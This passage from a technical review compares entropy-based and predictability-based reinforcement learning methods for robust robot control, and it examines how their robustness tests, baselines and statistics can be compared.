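*Viability of Future Actions* develops this idea for any task with failure states. It calls an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. In a state with $n$ viable actions, a safe policy's entropy is at most $\ln n$. The agent therefore tends to avoid states with few viable actions, and to a lesser extent the states that lead to them. In a grid world with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the most likely path further from the edge but made it longer.

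In practice the agent learns about failure through a penalty, which has to grow with the temperature $\beta$. An action whose soft Q-value is 10 points below that of a safe action is $e^{-10/\beta}$ times as likely as the safe one. This ratio is about 1/22,000 at $\beta=1$ but more than 1/3 at $\beta=10$. The paper proves that with a large enough penalty, the policy's most likely actions are always safe.

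It also proves that the best policy's total entropy rises with the temperature. Because the paper measures robustness by total entropy, this result alone does not show that the policy withstands noise. The evidence for that comes from tests on a pendulum and Hopper. The researchers trained SAC agents without external noise at several temperatures, then added uniform noise to each policy's most likely action for 100 episodes. On the pendulum, the reward favoured an angle of 40°, which the agent's motor was too weak to hold, and the agent failed beyond 90°. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and survived stronger noise.

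On Hopper, higher temperatures also made the policy more robust to action noise, but the robot moved more slowly. Although training rewarded randomness, some agents settled into nearly the most regular behaviour possible, standing still and collecting the reward for staying upright. The test measured how often the robot avoided failure, so standing still counted as a complete success.

### Planning with entropy

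*Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (Bok, Mirchev and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy while the robot is acting as well as during training. Its method, MELRO, first trains a model of the environment, a policy and a critic with an entropy bonus. At each step of deployment, it uses the model to simulate a short future and adjusts the average and spread of the planned actions to maximize the sum of predicted rewards, an entropy bonus and the critic's estimate of what follows. The robot then carries out the first action and plans again.

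Bok and colleagues trained agents in an open maze and then put three blocks between the start and the goal. A policy trained without entropy got stuck at the blocks every time. A maximum-entropy policy often got around them but did much worse in the open maze, while MELRO did well in both.

Bok and colleagues also changed the limb lengths and joint damping of simulated walking robots, or disabled single joints. They tested each method with ten random seeds and ten episodes per seed. On average, maximum-entropy policies outperformed ordinary ones, and planning improved both kinds. But when they disabled the Cheetah's back hip, the maximum-entropy policy got stuck at the start of every episode. With the back knee or front ankle disabled, both this policy and MELRO did slightly worse than the ordinary policy.

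MELRO had an advantage in these tests because Bok and colleagues tuned its planner separately for each disturbance. They found that a small entropy weight worked best for mild disturbances and a larger one for severe disturbances. A robot that meets an unknown disturbance cannot choose the weight this way. Bok and colleagues also compared MELRO with policies trained on randomly varied physics that included the test disturbances. Those policies did better on changed limbs and damping, while MELRO did better on disabled joints.

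Part of MELRO's benefit may come from better data. Models trained with maximum-entropy policies made smaller prediction errors under the disturbances, probably because the robot had tried more actions. Over 20 runs on a real robot arm, MELRO came 11.7% closer to its targets than the maximum-entropy policy alone. The policies trained without entropy were too unstable to run on the arm, which Bok and colleagues attribute to too little exploration.

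### A budget for cumulative entropy

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, set a target for the entropy of a whole trajectory:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]=\mathcal H_{\text{budget}}.$$

Separate critics estimate future reward and future entropy, so changes in the temperature no longer shift the values they learn. Unlike TERL, which minimises trajectory entropy, the method holds it at a target. It also sums the randomness of individual actions given the state, so it does not reward regular sequences.

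The constraint is closer to SAC's than its name suggests. If the training states follow the policy's own long-run distribution, the expected discounted sum is the average entropy per step divided by $1-\gamma$. Zhan and colleagues scale the budget by the same factor, so the two constraints differ only because the replay buffer contains states from older policies and the entropy critic makes errors.

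Zhan and colleagues tested the method, DSAC-E, on eight simulated tasks with five runs each. On Humanoid it reached a return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm it builds on. With separate critics but SAC's way of setting the temperature, the return was 11,786. The entropy budget for this task was equivalent to −20 nats per motor per step, which means a standard deviation of less than a billionth if the noise on each motor is Gaussian. The best result therefore came with a target of almost no randomness. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the robot's tendency to fall when its actions are too random.

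None of these tests perturbed the observations, actions or physics after training. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Mind Your Entropy* covers ten tasks, including manipulation and driving from camera images, but also reports only returns and training stability. These results therefore provide no evidence so far about the method's robustness.

### Predictability and randomness in one objective

Whether a reward for randomness contradicts a penalty for unpredictability depends on the form of the penalty. SPAC and MTC use $\ln q-\ln\pi$, which in SPAC penalizes actions that are harder to predict from the history than from the current state. TERL uses $\ln q$ alone.

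Suppose a motor command has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average also reacts to the state in a way that the history does not predict. If this reaction is Gaussian too, with standard deviation $\delta$, a perfect predictor based on the history gives

$$\mathbb E[\ln q-\ln\pi]=-\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \mathbb E[\ln q]=-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e(\sigma^2+\delta^2)\big),$$

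where the $\pi$ inside the last logarithm is the number 3.14. The table shows both bonuses in nats per step.

| Unpredicted reaction $\delta$ | Noise $\sigma$ | $\ln q-\ln\pi$ | $\ln q$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.27 |

As in the earlier comparison of MTC and TERL, noise by itself lowers $\ln q$ but not the difference $\ln q-\ln\pi$. When the policy reacts, however, more noise makes the reaction harder to predict, so the penalty based on this difference shrinks from 0.35 to 0.05 even though the policy reacts just as strongly. The reaction remains if the designer then switches off the noise for deployment.

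With SAC's own bonus included, the average extra reward per step is

$$\begin{aligned}\alpha(\ln q-\ln\pi)-\beta\ln\pi\;&\to\;-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi),\\ \alpha\ln q-\beta\ln\pi\;&\to\;-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)+(\beta-\alpha)\,\mathcal H(\pi).\end{aligned}$$

The first form, which adds $\ln q-\ln\pi$, leaves the reward for randomness intact. The second, which adds only $\ln q$, reduces that reward and turns it into a penalty once $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. On the walkway, a robot trained with $\beta=0.6$ takes the safe inner lane. The first form does not change this at any weight, because a predictor given the lane predicts the random leaning as well as the policy does. The second form with $\alpha=0.2$ lowers the weight on entropy to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.49, and the robot moves to the edge of the cliff. TERL's weights were far too small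 for such a shift, and its predictor also receives the next representation, which can reveal a random action.

The puck task fits the same pattern. A policy can choose its route by a coin flip and then follow it in a regular way. The difference $\ln q-\ln\pi$ does not penalize the flip, and the later actions follow from the route already taken. Such a policy would keep alternative routes available without reacting to every sensor reading.

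However, the adversary argument gives predictable policies little protection. If a fixed $q$ serves as the reference policy in the analysis by Brekelmans and colleagues, the guarantee covers adversarial cuts to a single action's reward of at most $\alpha\ln(1/q(a))$. This limit is $2.3\alpha$ for each of ten equally likely actions, but only $0.01\alpha$ for an action that $q$ predicts with 99% probability. MTC's robustness must therefore have another source, such as weaker reactions to sensor readings or a more stable gait.

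## How far the robustness tests can be compared

Experiments support each of the penalties in the earlier sections, but each research group chose its own disturbances, tasks and scores. The table compares the tests in the papers that introduced these methods and gives the strongest disturbance used in each.

| Method | Disturbance and greatest strength | Tasks | Training runs | Compared with | Score |
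|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPC | All observations missing; adversarial changes; heavier body parts; lower friction | 2 for missing observations, 1 for the rest | 5 in the main experiment | Uncompressed policies; for missing observations, three other methods | Return |
| SPAC and LZ-SAC | Observation noise 0.5 | 7 | 5 | SAC, MIRACLE | Normalised return, some retention |
| MTC | Observation noise 0.10; action noise 0.20; mass × 0.25 to 1.75 | 8 | 20 | SAC, RPC, SPAC, LZ-SAC | Return divided by the best method's |
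| TERL | Observation noise 0.10; action noise 0.30; mass × 0.5 to 1.5 | 6 | 20 | SAC, RPC, LZ-SAC | Return divided by the best method's; retention |
| Lyapunov penalty | Observation noise 1.0 | 6 | 3 | Dreamer V3 | Return |
| CATS | Observation noise of half each reading's usual standard deviation | 2 | 10 | No penalty, CAPS, L2C2, ASAP, LipsNet++ | Return |

SAC appears in four of these studies, so its results give a rough idea of how severe the tests are. Under the strongest observation noise, SAC kept 78% of its return in the TERL tests, 69% on Walker and 42% on Hopper in the CATS tests, and 30% in the LZ-SAC preprint (17% in the published version). These differences are larger than most differences between methods within one study, so retention figures from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods.

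Part of the difference comes from the units. The tests of LZ-SAC, MTC and TERL add the same amount of noise to every sensor reading. In the plots of Finger Spin in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about half the range of one reading and 0.5% of the range of another. Ahn and colleagues scale the noise to each reading's standard deviation. Their noise is uniform, so at the highest level, 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.29 times the reading's.

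The agents also act at different rates. Saanum and colleagues' agents hold each action for two to eight simulator steps, so they receive between 125 and 500 noisy observations per episode, and the noise in one observation can affect up to eight steps. MTC's recorded trajectories have 1,000 steps, which implies that its agents choose a new action and receive new noise at every step.

### Return and retention can both mislead

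Suppose three policies have the following returns:

| Policy | No noise | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise | Retention under strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 800 | 650 | 450 | 50% |
| B | 600 | 560 | 480 | 360 | 60% |
| C | 200 | 190 | 170 | 150 | 75% |

Policy A has a higher return than B at every noise level, but it loses 50% of its return while B loses 40%. The MTC and TERL plots divide all returns by the best method's noise-free return. Doing the same here with A's noise-free return changes neither comparison, because it divides every return by the same constant.

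Policy C has the highest retention. If a robot lying on the floor collects 150 points in this task, however, C loses everything it learned under strong noise, while A keeps 40% of what it scored above those 150 points (300 of 750).

A gap in noise-free return can also come from failed training runs. Suppose all 20 runs of one method reach 900, while 15 runs of another method reach 900 and the other five score zero, giving mean returns of 900 and 675. If noise cuts the return of every working policy by 20%, the means fall to 720 and 540. The first method then leads by 180 points, although its working policies are no more robust than the other method's. In this case retention correctly shows equal robustness, at 80% for both methods.

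The appendix to *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* also describes how a given increase in noise may do moderate harm to an undisturbed policy, more harm to one already subject to some noise, and hardly any to one that no longer works. Policies with different noise-free returns may be at different stages of this decline, so neither the absolute nor the percentage drop in return is fully comparable between them.

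The MTC paper's separate tests on Walker Stand largely avoid these problems, because MTC, RPC, LZ-SAC and SAC have nearly equal returns on that task without noise. But MTC's listed target for Walker Stand is the stricter of its two settings, and only two other tasks use it. Stricter targets made MTC more robust, so its advantage may be smaller on the five tasks with the looser target. Walker Walk, one of those five, would suit a second check because the four methods' mean returns without noise are within 3% of each other. Separate noise curves for that task would require no new training.

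### Shared baselines and conflicting re-runs

MTC and TERL both outperformed SAC, RPC and LZ-SAC, but the two results are not independent, because both papers report identical mean returns for these baselines on the four tasks that both cover. The mean returns for a second version of RPC also match.

If You and colleagues reused the SAC runs, an unlucky set would make both new methods look better. On Hopper Stand, MTC leads SAC by 250 points and TERL leads it by 237. SAC's 90% interval is ±114, compared with ±12 for MTC and ±19 for TERL, so nearly all the uncertainty in both leads would come from the same SAC runs. The errors in the two leads would have a correlation of about 0.98, so the second lead would add almost no evidence that SAC's true average is low.

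The second version of RPC shows how much the code matters. MTC's developers ran RPC with its original code and also rewrote it in the code base they used for MTC:

| Task | RPC, original code | RPC, rewritten | SAC | MTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 476 ± 101 | 568 ± 96 | 683 ± 114 | 933 ± 12 |
| Quadruped Walk | 598 ± 108 | 842 ± 77 | 738 ± 93 | 944 ± 5 |
| Walker Run | 604 ± 29 | 778 ± 25 | 767 ± 13 | 790 ± 9 |
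| Finger Spin | 921 ± 13 | 869 ± 19 | 955 ± 18 | 985 ± 2 |

The intervals of the two versions of RPC overlap on Hopper Stand but not on Quadruped Walk, where one version ranks above SAC and the other below it. The two versions differ by 244 points on that task, which is more than MTC's lead over SAC. The rewritten version had the higher mean on six of the eight tasks, so using it did not generally favour MTC.

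LZ-SAC did at least as well as SAC in the original experiments but had a lower mean on all eight tasks in the re-runs. If neither method were better and the tasks were independent, the same method would have the lower mean on all eight tasks in only 1 of 128 such experiments. However, the intervals clearly separate the two methods on only three tasks, and only one of these, Acrobot Swingup, was among the original tasks.

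Different training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Saanum and colleagues trained both SAC and LZ-SAC with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 transitions. MTC's developers kept these settings for LZ-SAC but trained SAC with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of at least 256. They note that their SAC results are stronger than those in earlier work. They therefore compared LZ-SAC with a better-tuned SAC, and LZ-SAC might also have improved with the new settings.

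SPAC did much worse in the MTC re-runs. Saanum and colleagues reported that it earned about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the Hopper, Cheetah and Walker tasks. In the re-runs, it earned 36% to 58% of LZ-SAC's return on the three of these tasks that both papers cover.

These re-runs are the closest thing in the table to an outside test of RPC and LZ-SAC, although the developers of rival methods ran them. All the table's results for MTC and TERL come from the group that developed both methods.

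### The missing comparison with one-step penalties

None of the tests in the table compares a trajectory-level penalty with a one-step penalty. SAC cannot be used to compare them indirectly either, because the tasks and their scoring differ. Ahn and colleagues used tasks from the Gymnasium library, where a good Hopper policy scores about 3,000 for hopping forwards, while MTC's Hopper only has to stand and can score at most 1,000.

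The comparison matters because CATS is much simpler than MTC, which needs an encoder, two recurrent predictors and several extra settings. A fair test would add the CATS penalty to the SAC code that MTC uses, give both methods the same tuning budget, and compare them on tasks where their noise-free returns are similar.

### Disturbances that persist, adapt or arrive late

The noise tests of SPAC, LZ-SAC, MTC, TERL and CATS draw new errors at every decision, but real disturbances often persist. A miscalibrated sensor keeps erring in the same direction, and wind keeps pushing the same way. The balancing example from the first section shows how much this can matter. With $g=1.1$, the gentle policy has $k=0.3$ and the strong one has $k=1$. The table gives the spread of the tilt under fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the final size of the tilt under a constant error $b$.

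| Disturbance | Gentle policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error, fresh at every step | $0.5\sigma$ | $1.0\sigma$ |
| Sensor error, constant | $1.5b$ | $1.1b$ |
| Action error, fresh at every step | $1.7\sigma$ | $1.0\sigma$ |
| Action error, constant | $5.0b$ | $1.1b$ |

The gentle policy handles independent sensor noise better but a constant sensor error worse. It starts to do worse once the correlation between successive errors exceeds about 0.8. Testing with independent noise therefore favours any penalty that works by making the policy react less. Of the disturbances used for MTC and TERL, only changed mass persists throughout an episode, and MTC's reported lead on that test is limited to small changes.

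Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study adversaries whose disturbances must change gradually. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

The first condition limits the size of the disturbance and the second limits how fast it changes. In most experiments $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. When $\bar\epsilon\ge2\epsilon$, the second condition has no effect.

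Liang and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished policy on five simulated robots. This is a harder test than random noise because the adversary learns that policy's weaknesses. Their method, GRAD, trains the agent and the adversary in turn as opponents in a game. Under gradual attacks on observations, it scored 45% higher on average than the strongest competing method. GRAD had an advantage because it had trained against gradual attacks, but on the Humanoid it also led by 17% under action attacks that did not have to be gradual.

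The results of such tests depend on how strong an attack the adversary finds. Against WocaR, a method that trains for the worst case, the attack did the most damage when the limit $\bar\epsilon$ was only 0.02 and became weaker as the limit loosened. A looser limit still allows the gradual attack, so an ideal adversary would do at least as much damage, but the adversaries with looser limits failed to find that attack. Liang and colleagues explain that strong attacks are easier to find when there are fewer options. A policy that survives a learned attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one.

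Their comparison included no trajectory-level penalty. RPC's tests did include adversarial attacks, but those followed the gradient of an estimated value instead of learning from repeated attempts. A learning adversary might exploit a regular gait by working out when in each stride to push, but this would need to be tested.

Delays are also missing from the table, and they can favour the opposite kind of policy. If the balancing robot reacts to the tilt one step late, its motion without noise follows

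$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t-k\,x_{t-1}.$$

With $k=0.3$, the tilt eventually shrinks by 40% per step, but with $k=1$ the robot swings back and forth indefinitely. So a policy that reacts strongly can handle constant errors better but delays worse. RPC's latent dynamics model might help with delays by predicting the current representation from an old one, much as it fills in for missing observations.

Real hardware combines persistent errors, delays and unfamiliar physics. CATS is the only method in the table that was tested on a real robot, and that test ran only one policy per method on a robot arm.

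### Statistics with few training runs

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent to a single laboratory rat and an algorithm to a subspecies. Testing one rat many times measures that rat precisely, but a claim about the subspecies needs many rats. Similarly, the 50 test episodes per agent in the LZ-SAC experiments do not make up for having only five training runs. Liang and colleagues trained each configuration ten times, but their error bars show only how the run with the median robustness varied over 100 episodes, not how the ten runs differed.

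For $n$ training runs with mean $\bar X$ and standard deviation $s$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar X\pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor $t$ corrects for estimating $s$ from few runs. The interval extends $2.5s$ on each side with three runs (the Lyapunov penalty), $1.2s$ with five (LZ-SAC), $0.7s$ with ten (CATS) and $0.5s$ with 20 (MTC and TERL). The published error bars follow different conventions. Those for MTC and TERL are 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than 95% intervals at 20 runs. The noise plot for LZ-SAC shows a single standard error.

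*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how quickly the uncertainty falls in practice as runs are added. Across eight tasks, the 95% interval was about ±40% of the mean with three runs and ±22% with five, and further runs helped little. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three gave similar results by chance. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 runs because the agent occasionally failed to learn.

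*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of an Atari games benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues (2021). It found that when researchers compared simple averages of five runs per game, a change that had no effect looked like an improvement more than half the time.

How many runs are enough depends on the difference that one hopes to detect, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the 5% level is

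$$n\approx 15.7\,\Big(\frac{s}{d}\Big)^2\quad\text{runs per method}.$$

SAC's interval on Hopper Stand implies a standard deviation of about 300 points between runs. If both methods varied that much, detecting a difference of 250 points, MTC's lead there, would take about 23 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 100 points would take about 140. MTC varied far less, so 20 runs were enough to detect its lead, but they would be too few to detect small differences between two methods that both sometimes fail.

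Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. In the earlier example with five failed runs out of 20, the ordinary mean is 675 and the interquartile mean is 900. For robustness tests, this would help separate the quality of working policies from the reliability of training. It would also hide the failed runs, which matter if a designer can do only one training run, so both averages are useful.

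Tuning can also bias a comparison. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends choosing settings on one group of runs and reporting results from another. If a researcher tries two equally good settings and reports the higher score from the same runs, that score is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. With eight settings, the average bias is 1.4 standard errors. You et al. tried two penalty weights for TERL on each task. Even if they reported the same runs they used to choose the weight, the expected bias on Humanoid Walk would be only about 17 points, compared with TERL's lead of 162 points over SAC.

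The number of disturbance levels can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The MTC and TERL papers each test 15 combinations of disturbance and strength. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. But the 15 tests in each paper are not independent, because they all use the same trained policies, so a method could come out ahead in all of them because of one lucky set of runs.
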